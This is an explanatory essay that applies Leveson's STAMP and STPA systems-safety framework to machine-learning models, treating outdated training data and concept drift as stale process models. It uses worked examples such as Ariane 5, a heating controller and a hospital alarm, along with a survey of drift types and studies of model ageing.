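# Out-of-date training data and concept drift as stale process models in learned controllers

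## What is a process model, and why do accidents follow when it is wrong?

A process model is a controller's representation of the thing it controls. A controller is any person or machine that issues actions, and the controlled process is whatever those actions affect, such as a room, a chemical reactor or an aircraft. A pilot has a process model in mind, and engineers build a much smaller one into an autopilot. If the process changes and the model doesn't, the controller continues to take actions that suited the old conditions. This can happen to machine-learning systems because much of their process model comes from training data, which reflect conditions at the time of collection. One form of this problem is concept drift, a change over time in how outcomes depend on the inputs used to predict them.

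### Safety as a control problem

Safety engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks, overloads another, and so on until the loss. They therefore try to prevent accidents with more reliable parts, spare parts, and barriers between one failure and the next. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that this explanation leaves out many modern accidents, in which every part does what its designers specified. The book presents her alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP).

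Leveson often uses the example of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that had to shut off its descent engines when sensors in its legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for practitioners, point out that no component failed. In Leveson's description, the system did not enforce the constraint that the engines must stay on until the craft reaches the ground. Component failures still matter in STAMP, but as one of several things that a system has to control.

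The basic unit of the theory is a control loop. A controller sends an action to the process, usually through an actuator such as a valve or a motor. The process responds to the action and to outside disturbances. Sensors measure the result and send it back to the controller as feedback. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, then chooses its next action based on the updated model. Leveson takes four conditions from control theory: every controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Control loops also form a hierarchy. The manager of an oil refinery, for example, is a controller who needs a model of how well the crew maintains the safety equipment and how much safety training the workforce has had.

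### What the model contains

Leveson says that every process model, human or automated, contains the same types of information, which are the required relations among the system's variables, the current state, and the ways the state can change. Her simplest example is a thermostat. With illustrative values of 20 °C for the setpoint and 17 °C for the room, the required relation is that the room should not be colder than the setpoint. The current state is 17 °C with the heater off, and the state can change because the heater warms the room when it is on. Since the room is colder than the setpoint, the thermostat turns the heater on. As the room warms, each new sensor reading replaces the last, and the thermostat turns the heater off at 20 °C.

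The sensor updates only the thermostat's information about the current state. Suppose a landlord replaces the radiator with a unit that blows cold air and wires it to the same switch. The reading of 17 °C is still accurate, but the assumption that "on" means warmer is now false, and the thermostat has no way to receive a correction. It will run the cold air indefinitely because the room never reaches 20 °C. More complex controllers store this kind of information as numbers. Leveson and Thomas remark in a footnote that the tuned constants of a PID controller, the standard type in industry, represent beliefs about how the process responds, and that wrong constants can make the controller unstable.

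Engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing that the car-deck doors were shut. Leveson separates the designer's model of a plant from the operator's model and from the plant itself. The designer's model comes first and describes averages, such as a valve's typical closing time. The operator's model comes partly from training on the designer's model and partly from experience. The plant differs from the design on the day it opens and keeps changing. Operators discover these differences partly by experimenting, sometimes beyond safe limits. Leveson thinks designers who automate operators "out of the loop" often overlook how much the operators' models depended on this experimentation.

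### Unsafe control actions

A wrong model does harm through the actions that follow from it. To look for such actions before an accident, analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. They settle which losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, examine each control action for ways in which it could lead to a hazard, and then work back to the reasons why it might occur. Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe control actions into four kinds, which they illustrate with the automatic brake of an airliner:

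- The controller does not give an action that safety requires. The brake stays off while the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing.
- The controller gives an action that creates a hazard. The brake comes on during a normal takeoff.
- The controller gives the action too early, too late or out of order. The brake comes on too long after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

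Leveson and Thomas call their list of the ways a control action can be unsafe provably complete, and they count too little braking, or braking on one side only, as providing a hazardous action. Braking is right on landing but wrong on takeoff, so the definition of an unsafe action always includes its context, and the controller's only information about that context is its process model. Leveson and Thomas trace possible causes of the brakes staying off after landing. In one scenario, the anti-skid system pulses the brakes, the wheels briefly stop turning, and the process model wrongly indicates that the aircraft has stopped. In another, the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and do not spin up, so the model still indicates that the aircraft is in the air. The braking rule is sound in both scenarios, but the process model is wrong about the aircraft's state.

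How much more STPA finds than older methods is less certain. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that it had found everything the traditional methods found, and many more scenarios, in all of the evaluations. In her 2026 paper, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson is more guarded about HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method, which searches for deviations from intended operation. She concedes that very few scientific comparisons exist and most of the published ones have methodological weaknesses. The account of process models does not depend on these comparisons, since an analyst could accept it and still prefer HAZOP for finding hazards.

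### How a model and its process come apart

Leveson's book describes several ways a process model can be wrong, and one is that it is wrong from the start. For example, a Milstar military satellite never reached its proper orbit because the data tape used by the launcher's attitude-control software contained a typing error. Each group of testers thought another group had run the software with the real tape.

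Feedback may also be missing or false. Before an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, its cockpit displays had dropped the waypoints (coordinates that mark a route) behind the aircraft, and the crew were searching for one of them without realising they had passed it. The false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander is an example of false feedback. A controller can also receive accurate feedback but update its model wrongly, for example by recording an aircraft as stopped when its wheel speed is only momentarily zero.

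Time lags can also make a process model wrong. A water utility can test for residual chlorine and get a quick hint of contamination, or analyse water samples and get a more accurate answer later. An operator who waits for the more accurate answer works from an old model in the meantime.

A stale process model is a wrong one that was once adequate, and somebody may well have checked it. One way a model becomes stale is *asynchronous evolution*, a term Leveson borrows from the French ergonomist Jacques Leplat. It occurs when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. Engineers may make a change carefully and still neglect its effect elsewhere, or a part may deteriorate. Leveson's examples include implanted pacemakers, whose hazard analysis assumed that the patient was an adult who would lie quietly in the doctor's office during programming. Doctors then began to implant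 them in children. Another is the 1994 incident in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The fighters had newer jam-resistant radios, whose transmissions the helicopters could not receive. A third is the loss of contact with the SOHO spacecraft in 1998, which happened partly because operators had not heard about a changed procedure.

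### Ariane 5

A well-documented example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the causes in detail.

Two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, measured Ariane 5's attitude and movement and sent the data to a main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the unit before lift-off and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although it served no purpose by then. On earlier Arianes, keeping the routine running let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch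 sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons".

The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can go no higher than 32,767. Engineers had reviewed conversions of this type and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin kept the values in range, and because they wanted to hold the computer's workload to 80 per cent. They were right about Ariane 4, whose path over the first 40 seconds could not push the value past the limit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

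About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded its limit. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor on any such error, so the standby unit stopped, and the active unit stopped about a twentieth of a second later. The standby unit was no help as a backup because it ran the same software, with the same assumption. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

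Leveson cites the flight twice, and two different models went wrong in it. The main computer's model of the rocket's attitude was accurate until the units stopped, and then false feedback made it wrong within moments. The assumption about horizontal velocity had been wrong ever since the project moved the software to a new rocket, and no measurement in flight would have corrected it. This second fault also belongs under process models, although Leveson classifies it under control algorithms. A limit on how fast the rocket can move sideways is a belief about how the process can change, wherever the programmer puts it.

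The project missed several chances to catch the error. The board found no justification in the source code for leaving the variables unprotected, and thought the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier had no reason to test against it. Simulations of the whole flight could also have exposed the error, but in 1992 the project had decided to use software stand-ins for the units, partly because it regarded the units as already qualified. When investigators later ran the units' software with the real trajectory, the failure reappeared. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and put trajectory data into specifications and tests. In *Ariane 501* (1996), a summary of the findings, the European Space Agency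 promised that the alignment routine would stop after lift-off and that tests would simulate real trajectories on the units' electronics.

The board accurately attributed the failure to "specification and design errors". But the same design had flown on Ariane 4 without this fault, and it became an error because of asynchronous evolution.

Everybody knew that Ariane 5 was a new rocket, but a slow change is harder to notice when the name stays the same. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands while operators were warming it up with ethylbenzene after maintenance. Leveson reports that everyone believed the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, and earlier tests had shown no reaction. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents at other Shell sites had not corrected the belief at Moerdijk. The operators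 thought the start-up was going too slowly and added heat. A routine check for changes in the catalyst, of the sort Leveson calls an assumption-based leading indicator, could have exposed the risk.

### Models fitted to data

Machine learning builds a model from records instead of from an engineer's analysis. Suppose the owner of a building wants to predict how much heat it will need each day. Her training data are last winter's records of each day's outdoor temperature (the input) and heat used (the outcome). She chooses a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as heat = *a* × (20 − outdoor temperature) + *b*. Training is the computer's search for the values of *a* and *b* that bring the formula closest to the recorded outcomes. Large modern systems are trained in broadly the same way, but with billions of parameters and far more complicated formulas. She then enters tomorrow's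 forecast temperature to get a prediction. She is assuming, though nothing in the formula shows it, that future days will resemble the recorded ones, or in statistical terms, that new data follow the training distribution. If she insulates the roof over the summer, *a* will be too large from the first cold day until someone fits the formula again.

Safety analysts have begun to apply STPA to systems with learned parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts agents built on language models as possible controllers, alongside people, teams and ordinary programs. *RL-STPA* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. It notes that the steps of STPA map clearly onto components that engineers have designed, but that analysts have to reinterpret the steps for a control policy learned in training.

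## In what sense does a trained model contain a process model?

A learned controller, like a thermostat, gets one part of its process model, the current state, from live inputs such as sensor readings. All its information about how the variables depend on each other and how the process responds to an action is in its fitted parameters. Most deployed systems keep those parameters fixed between training runs, so a controller with accurate sensors can still be using relations learned years ago.

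Leveson also counts the required relations, meaning the goals, as part of a process model, and these are harder to place. A thermostat's setpoint is separate from the rest of the device, and anyone can change it with a dial. Some learned systems also keep the goal outside the model, for instance as a threshold above which a score sets off an alarm. In others, training rewards progress towards the goal, and the goal ends up in the same parameters as everything else.

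### A heating controller after insulation

Suppose the building owner from the previous section hands her heating over to a controller that sets the boiler's power once an hour. It relies on a formula that she fits to last winter's records:

change in indoor temperature over the next hour = (*P* − *K* × (indoor − outdoor temperature)) / *C*

Here *P* is the boiler's power, *K* is the rate at which the building loses heat, and *C* is the heat needed to warm it by one degree. Suppose the fit gives *K* = 0.5 kW per degree and *C* = 5 kWh per degree. The controller uses the formula to choose the power that should bring the room to 20 °C within the hour. Over the summer she insulates the building, which halves *K* to 0.25, and nobody refits the formula.

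On a morning when it is 0 °C outside, the sensor correctly reads 18 °C. The controller allows 10 kWh to warm the building by two degrees and 9 kWh for losses, and sets the boiler to 19 kW. The real losses are now 4.5 kWh, so the room reaches 20.9 °C. The next reading is also correct, and the controller cuts the power, but it still overestimates the losses. The room settles at about 21 °C, a degree too warm, until the weather changes.

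Frequent readings keep this error small. If the controller instead chose a single power setting in the evening to hold 20 °C for eight hours, it would choose 10 kW, twice what the building now loses, and the room would be close to 27 °C by morning. The sensor and the mistake about *K* are the same in both cases, so the harm from an old relation depends heavily on how long a controller goes between readings.

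The information needed to correct *K* was available from the first hour, when the formula predicted 20 °C and the room reached 20.9 °C. The controller could soon have worked out the new value if it had compared each prediction with the next reading, but it uses each reading only as the starting point for its next calculation.

The designer partly chooses what counts as state and what counts as a relation. If the owner had fitted her formula to records from many buildings, with insulation thickness as an input, then insulation would be part of the state and she could enter the new thickness. A model that takes in a long history of readings might pick up the change without that input. The relations that go stale are the ones that the designers treated as constant or that stayed constant in their limited data.

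### Models that nobody wrote down

*K* appears explicitly in the heating formula. A neural network trained to turn readings directly into boiler settings contains no number labelled *K*, and it isn't obvious that it contains a process model at all. Leveson allows for a model "embedded in the control logic", so the network has one by that definition, but this doesn't establish whether it encodes how its process behaves.

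For one class of systems the answer is yes, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved. They consider a policy, which is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. The goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals. The policy has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let *p* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. Someone who can put goals to the policy and watch its choices can then estimate *p* with an error of at most

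√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from goals that offer the policy two incompatible options. A competent policy picks the option that is more likely to succeed, so its choice gives information about the underlying probabilities. If *p* is one half and the policy always does as well as possible on goals 51 steps deep, the error is at most 0.1. With goals only two steps deep, the bound is about 0.7, which is too loose to rule out any possible estimate.

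The theorem is less informative about rare events, because the relative error can be very large when *p* is small. A policy can be highly competent without encoding unlikely transitions, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Richens and colleagues also show that a policy that pursues only immediate outcomes reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to policies that observe only part of their environment or choose partly at random, although random policies yield a worse estimate.

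Both the proof and its application to stale models depend on the assumption that the transition probabilities do not change over time. The policy encodes the world in which it is competent. If that world changes and the policy stays frozen, it responds to every history and goal as it did before, so the extraction procedure would still recover the old probabilities.

The theorem does not cover systems that only predict, such as a model that scores a patient's risk. These contain something narrower than a process model in Leveson's sense. A risk model represents how measurements relate to outcomes under whatever treatment the patients in the records received. It usually does not represent what a different treatment would have done, so whoever acts on the score has to supply that knowledge.

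### Who the controller is

Whose process model is at issue depends on how people use the learned component. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems and draws on the experience to propose a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One of the three is a linear model, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in pre-term infants before clinicians suspect it. The clinician decides what to do and is therefore the controller, while the model's score is part of the feedback. If the relations in the model go stale, the clinician's own view of the infant may still contradict the score.

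This changes if the hospital requires clinicians to follow the alert. Rismani and colleagues point out that the system then constrains the clinical decision and is in effect a controller. The same is true of a fixed rule that orders a blood test whenever the score passes a threshold. The score and the rule together control the process, and the loop contains no second process model that could lead to a different decision.

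Their second case is a reinforcement learning system, under development in Canada, that would set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without human intervention. The learned policy and the pump are the controllers. If the patient's response to insulin changed and the policy did not, the pump would deliver the wrong dose.

A controller that keeps learning in use adds another control loop. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, divide such a system into a managed system, which acts on the environment, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and changes its configuration. They treat the managing system's store of knowledge as a process model that its components share. If the heating controller refitted *K* every night, the refitting procedure would itself be a controller, and the heating controller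 would be its controlled process. The refitting could also introduce errors of its own, since data from one night with a window open would make the building look badly insulated.

Diemert and Weber sort adaptations by their effect on safety:

- Type 0 adaptations do not affect any safety-critical function.
- In Type I, the managing system chooses among settings that engineers have already shown to be safe in all operating conditions.
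- In Type II, it also chooses from a fixed set, but each setting is safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check before it switches.
- In Type III, nobody can list the options or show that they are safe in advance, so the system has to assess them while it runs.

If safety depended on the heating, a controller that switched between two values of *K*, one for an insulated building and one for an uninsulated building, would be Type II. A controller that could fit any value of *K* would be Type III, as would most neural networks that keep training on live data.

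These assignments involve judgement. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a scenario in which an AI developer deploys coding agents internally. They say that deciding what counts as a controller is interpretive and that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures. An analyst who draws the sepsis model as a sensor will ask what the clinician believes about it, while one who draws it as a controller will ask whether its fitted relations still hold, and a hospital needs both answers.

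### Process model or control algorithm?

STAMP distinguishes a controller's process model from its control algorithm. Thomas's teaching slides, *STPA Introduction* (2024), describe the process model as beliefs formed from feedback and other information, and the control algorithm as what determines the right action given those beliefs. By that definition, the old value of *K* is a false belief and belongs in the process model.

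Leveson's own diagram of control flaws, however, puts "process changes" under the control algorithm, next to flaws in its creation and incorrect modification. Her text explains that the process may change and make the algorithm unsafe. Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2017) keeps process changes under decision making. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas likewise lists an algorithm that becomes inadequate over time, and its four causes of a flawed process model all concern feedback or other information. The heating controller receives accurate readings on time, so on a quick reading of that list the fault seems to be in the algorithm. But the handbook's footnote on PID controllers, which treats tuned constants as beliefs about the process, supports calling it a process-model flaw.

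The heating controller is simple enough to settle the question by experiment. If the owner replaces 0.5 with 0.25 without changing the rule for choosing power, the controller works properly, so the fault was in the belief. Nobody can do this with a neural policy, because its parameters encode both how the building responds and what to do about it, and retraining changes the two together. The procedure of Richens and colleagues could extract a model from a suitable policy, but correcting the extracted copy would not change the policy.

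For reinforcement learning, PHASE treats the agent's map of its environment as the process model and its reward model as the control algorithm. This fits a system that plans with an explicit map, but many other systems use the reward only during training, not to choose actions afterwards. Elsewhere in the paper, Rismani and colleagues assign changes in a model's latent representation (the patterns it forms internally) to the process model, and a training deficiency to the control algorithm. A network that has gone stale could therefore fall under either heading.

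Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, define an AI controller's process model as its understanding of the process from training and any later fine-tuning. By this definition, a network whose training is out of date has an out-of-date process model. But they analyze only the human controllers who oversee an AI, so they treat a shift away from the training conditions as something the human has failed to notice.

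Whether an analyst places the fault in the algorithm or in the process model affects what they look for. If the fault is in the algorithm, the natural remedy is to redesign or retrain it, and Leveson adds that updating it effectively requires a retrievable record of the original assumptions. If the fault is in the process model, the analyst asks what feedback would have revealed the change and whether the controller receives it. The heating controller lacks a comparison of predicted with actual temperature, which fits the handbook's category of necessary feedback that does not exist. The process-model reading seems more useful for stale networks, because retraining corrects the relations once, while the missing feedback would also show when they next need correcting.

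The classification also affects who gets the blame. Rismani and colleagues use these categories to trace gaps in the data to missing feedback between the data and model teams, a training deficiency to the control algorithm, and a clinician's misunderstanding of an alert to the clinician's process model. Classifying a stale network as a problem with the algorithm sends it back to developers who may have trained it properly on data that were current at the time.

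### What the adapted methods add and omit

Standard STPA can analyse a system with a learned part, but analysts tend to draw the control structure around the system in operation, which leaves out the earlier development work that produced the fitted relations. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) selected 31 of 144 candidate papers that connected STPA or STAMP with machine learning or autonomous systems. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process as well as operation, and none looked inside the learned component.

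DeepSTPA draws control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and for the individual layers of a network. In a trial on a car emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning, the reported unsafe control actions included an incomplete reward function, a wrong training setting, and a network layer that extracts too little information from its input. An analyst who looked only at the braking system in operation would see a missing or wrong brake signal but could not trace it to these sources.

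Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but also more costly and difficult. They base these ratings on their own comparison with an earlier published analysis, not on hazard counts from independent teams. The larger problem for stale models is that every fault they report was present when the developers released the system. They describe development as a spiral in which new data may lead to new models, but the unsafe control actions in the braking case do not include keeping a once-adequate model in service after the roads or the cars have changed.

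PHASE is better on this point because it includes the people around the model. In its third case, on text-to-image models, Rismani and colleagues note that developers often use datasets that another group collected at another time, with no feedback between the two groups. Old relations can get into a new model this way. They also add a category of loss scenario for systems whose capabilities change after release. But the changes they list (retraining, updates and expanded use) all happen to the AI or its users, so the category does not clearly cover a sepsis model that stays the same while the infants on the ward change. The evidence is also uneven, since the insulin analysis drew on eight months of meetings with researchers, while the sepsis analysis drew mainly on one meeting and a published article.

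*RL-STPA* examines a trained policy's behaviour instead of looking inside it. Analysts divide a mission into phases, test the policy on each one in simulation, and disturb the conditions to see where it fails. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated delivery drone flying through a forest. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the drone succeeded every time in still air and in a breeze of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate was 95 per cent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9, and 40 per cent at 18. The paper therefore sets 4.5 metres per second as the limit for safe use.

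Tests of this kind use the controller's behaviour to measure the range of conditions its process model covers, so they work even when nobody can separate the model from the algorithm. The drone's model was incomplete from the start because its training had included too little wind. The same tests could also expose a model that was once adequate but is now out of date, though only if the analysts think to simulate what has changed. The simulator is also a process model, and if it is out of date, the policy will pass tests that no longer match real conditions. The choice of measure matters too, since in still air the drone scored 100 per cent while breaking the requirement to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The paper proposes extra training in wind but reports no results from it, and it leaves monitoring during operation to future work.

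## What kinds of change put a trained model out of date?

The simulated delivery drone did badly because it met stronger winds than its training had included. The heating controller went wrong for a different reason: the weather was familiar, but the building now lost heat at half the old rate. Both are cases of distribution shift, the general name for any difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. To tell them apart, statisticians start from the joint distribution, written P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of an input X and an outcome Y. For an alarm on a hospital ward, X might be a patient's pulse and temperature, and Y whether the patient deteriorates within a day. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

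P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given an input, is what a predictive model tries to estimate. In the other factoring, P(Y) is how common each outcome is, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs look like among patients with that outcome. Three kinds of shift follow:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. More patients arrive with a fever, but a fever of 39 °C carries the same risk as before.
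- *Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Fewer patients deteriorate, but those who do have the same signs.
- *Concept drift* is a change over time in P(Y|X). The same readings now go with a different risk.

Authors define "drift" differently. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y) and "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X). *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" only for changes in P(Y|X). A report that concept drift damaged a model may therefore refer to a change in the data that left P(Y|X) the same.

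Covariate shift would not harm a model that had learned P(Y|X) exactly. Real models fit best where their training data are plentiful, so they do worse when rare inputs become common. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a weather model trained only on autumn data and then used in winter. Developers can often correct for covariate shift by reweighting the old records, giving a record with input *x* the weight P_new(*x*)/P_old(*x*). If frosty days made up 5 per cent of the training data and now make up 50 per cent of days, each frosty record gets a weight of ten. Reweighting needs no new outcomes, but it does need some old records of the right kind, so it could not make up for a lack of data on storms that the drone had never flown in.

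### The same alarm with fewer cases

Suppose the ward alarm catches 80 per cent of the patients who will deteriorate and stays silent for 90 per cent of those who will not. If 10 per cent of 1,000 patients deteriorate, it sounds for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. So 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47 per cent, are true.

If the prevalence then falls to 2 per cent, while cases and non-cases each look as they did before, the alarm sounds for 16 of the 20 cases and 98 of the 980 others, so only 16 of 114 alarms are true, or 14 per cent. The model is unchanged, and it still catches 80 per cent of cases and clears 90 per cent of non-cases. But nurses who learned that about half the alarms were real now answer about six false alarms for every true one, so their own model of the alarm is out of date.

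The model is simple to correct without retraining if developers know the new prevalence. An alarm multiplies the odds of deterioration by 0.8/0.1, or 8. The odds before an alarm have fallen from 1:9 to 1:49, so the odds after it have fallen from 8:9 to 8:49. Developers can correct any risk score from the model by multiplying its odds by 9/49, or about 0.18.

This correction changes patients' scores but not their order. The AUROC, the most common measure of a risk model, depends only on that order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Label shift alone does not change the AUROC, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would not notice the extra false alarms.

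The risk associated with an alarm has fallen from 47 to 14 per cent, so strictly speaking, label shift usually causes concept drift as well. Khan and Sadaoui list a change in the class distribution among the causes of real drift. The separate name is still useful because changing a single number corrects label shift.

### The same signs with a different meaning

Suppose the prevalence is 10 per cent again and a new disease reaches the ward. It causes fever and a fast pulse early on, when it poses little danger, and patients deteriorate later, when their temperature and pulse are back to normal. The disease replaces enough of the old illnesses that the alarm still sounds for 170 patients in 1,000. As before, 100 patients deteriorate, but the alarm sounds for only 40 of them.

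| Per 1,000 patients | Original ward | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 | 130 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 | 60 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 14% | 24% |

A hospital that counted alarms and deteriorations separately would find both totals unchanged, although the alarm now misses three times as many cases.

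Reweighting the old records cannot repair this. It gives all old patients with the same readings the same weight, so it changes how much they count in the data but not the share of them who deteriorated. If the only input is whether the alarm sounded, that share stays at 47 per cent whatever weights the developers choose, while the true figure is now 24 per cent. Correcting for prevalence doesn't help either, because the prevalence is the same. Only the records of patients who have had the new disease contain the missing information, so somebody has to collect their outcomes. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* that methods for correcting concept drift typically need such labelled data from the current population, and that hospitals can rarely get it, partly because of the cost of having experts repeatedly label new records.

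Khan and Sadaoui also sort drift by its pace. Sudden drift happens at one moment, as when a builder insulates a house over a weekend. In gradual drift, the old and new relations coexist while the new one becomes more common, as when the new disease accounts for a tenth of fevers one month and half of them a few months later. Incremental drift passes through intermediate values, like insulation that sags a little every year. Recurrent drift brings back an old relation, as when the tenants open their windows every summer. The difference between gradual and incremental drift affects what a model can learn from new data. Halfway through a gradual change, a model fitted to recent records learns an average of two relations that may suit neither group of patients, whereas in an incremental change the most recent records describe the current relation fairly well.

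### Hidden context

P(Y|X) can change even when the underlying process does not. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) attributes this to a hidden context, a variable that affects the outcome but is not among the recorded inputs. One of its examples is a program that moved work between computers in a cluster when some became overloaded. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on the kind of work it was doing, such as how often its jobs used the disk, but the program's only inputs were queue lengths.

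The same change can be concept drift or covariate shift, depending on what the program records. Suppose that a computer with ten jobs waiting is overloaded 80 per cent of the time if the jobs are heavy and 20 per cent of the time if they are light. When a quarter of such computers have heavy jobs, the chance of overload at that queue length is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35 per cent. When three quarters of them do, it is 65 per cent. If the program records only queue length, this is concept drift. If it also records job type, this is covariate shift, because the chance of overload for a given queue length and job type has not changed.

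Insulation thickness was a hidden context for the heating controller. Where engineers can measure such a variable, adding a sensor may help more than retraining, but only if the training records include both contexts. A laboratory test for the new disease would not have fixed the ward alarm right away, because the old records include no patients who had the disease.

Widmer and Kubat's learning programs keep a window of recent examples and shorten it when they detect signs of drift. Because hidden contexts often return, as seasons do, the programs also store old descriptions for reuse. This approach relies on stable stretches between changes. Widmer and Kubat cite a theoretical result that no learner can follow drift without some restriction on it. An extreme example is a rule that flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every case.

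### Faults that look like drift

The recorded data can also change while the world stays the same. Sadeghian and colleagues define data corruption as an upstream fault that alters the observed inputs but not the relation the model should learn, so adapting to it is an error. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. Inactive customers cancel more often. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, or because a database join has failed and the software has filled the gaps with zeros.

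Suppose the service has 2,000 customers. Of the 200 who are inactive, 60 per cent cancel, and of the 1,800 who are active, 5 per cent do, which makes 210 cancellations. The join then fails for half of the customers, so 900 active customers appear inactive. The apparently inactive group now has 1,100 members, of whom 165, or 15 per cent, cancel. A model that learned the original rates predicts 705 cancellations in total, more than three times the real number. Its errors look like concept drift, because the cancellation rate among customers with no recorded activity has fallen from 60 to 15 per cent. If the service retrains on these records, the model will learn the 15 per cent rate and will underestimate the risk of truly inactive customers once an engineer fixes the join.

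Leest and colleagues tested how much misdiagnosing the cause of shifted inputs distorts estimates of a model's accuracy. They estimated the F1 score of a cancellation model (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) without using current outcomes. Reweighting, which assumes that the population has changed, was off by 0.01 on average when customers' behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method that assumes the records have changed but the outcomes have not was off by 0.41 and 0.05 in the same two cases. When both changes happened together, each method did worse than assuming that the model's performance had not changed. An analyst cannot tell from the shifted inputs alone which assumption is right, and has to know something about how the data reached the model.

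Whether a fault counts as corruption or drift also depends on whether anyone will repair it. If nurses permanently start entering temperatures an hour later, the alarm will normally run with the temperature missing, and a model that never adapts will keep making errors.

### How quickly models age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how commonly models get worse with age. The researchers fitted four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets, which covered weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 US shares. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on the year before a random date, tested it a random number of days later, and divided its error by its error at the time of training. They report degradation in 91 per cent of the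 128 pairs of model and dataset.

The 91 per cent figure is not a rate for deployed models in general, because 26 of the 32 datasets come from airports and the stock market, and Vela and colleagues do not say how large an increase in error counted as degradation. They also argue that ageing is separate from drift, partly because one neural network deteriorated after a good first year while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. This is good evidence that the choice of model affects how much a change in the data raises error. It does not show that models age without such a change, because a frozen model's expected error is an average over P(X,Y) and cannot rise unless P(X,Y) changes. The change may be hard to see. Some of the errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle even though plots of the original data had no visible seasonal pattern.

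In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built replicas of commercial sepsis-prediction models and tested them on a public hospital database. Some models' performance declined over a decade, and the largest drop was from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to random guessing.

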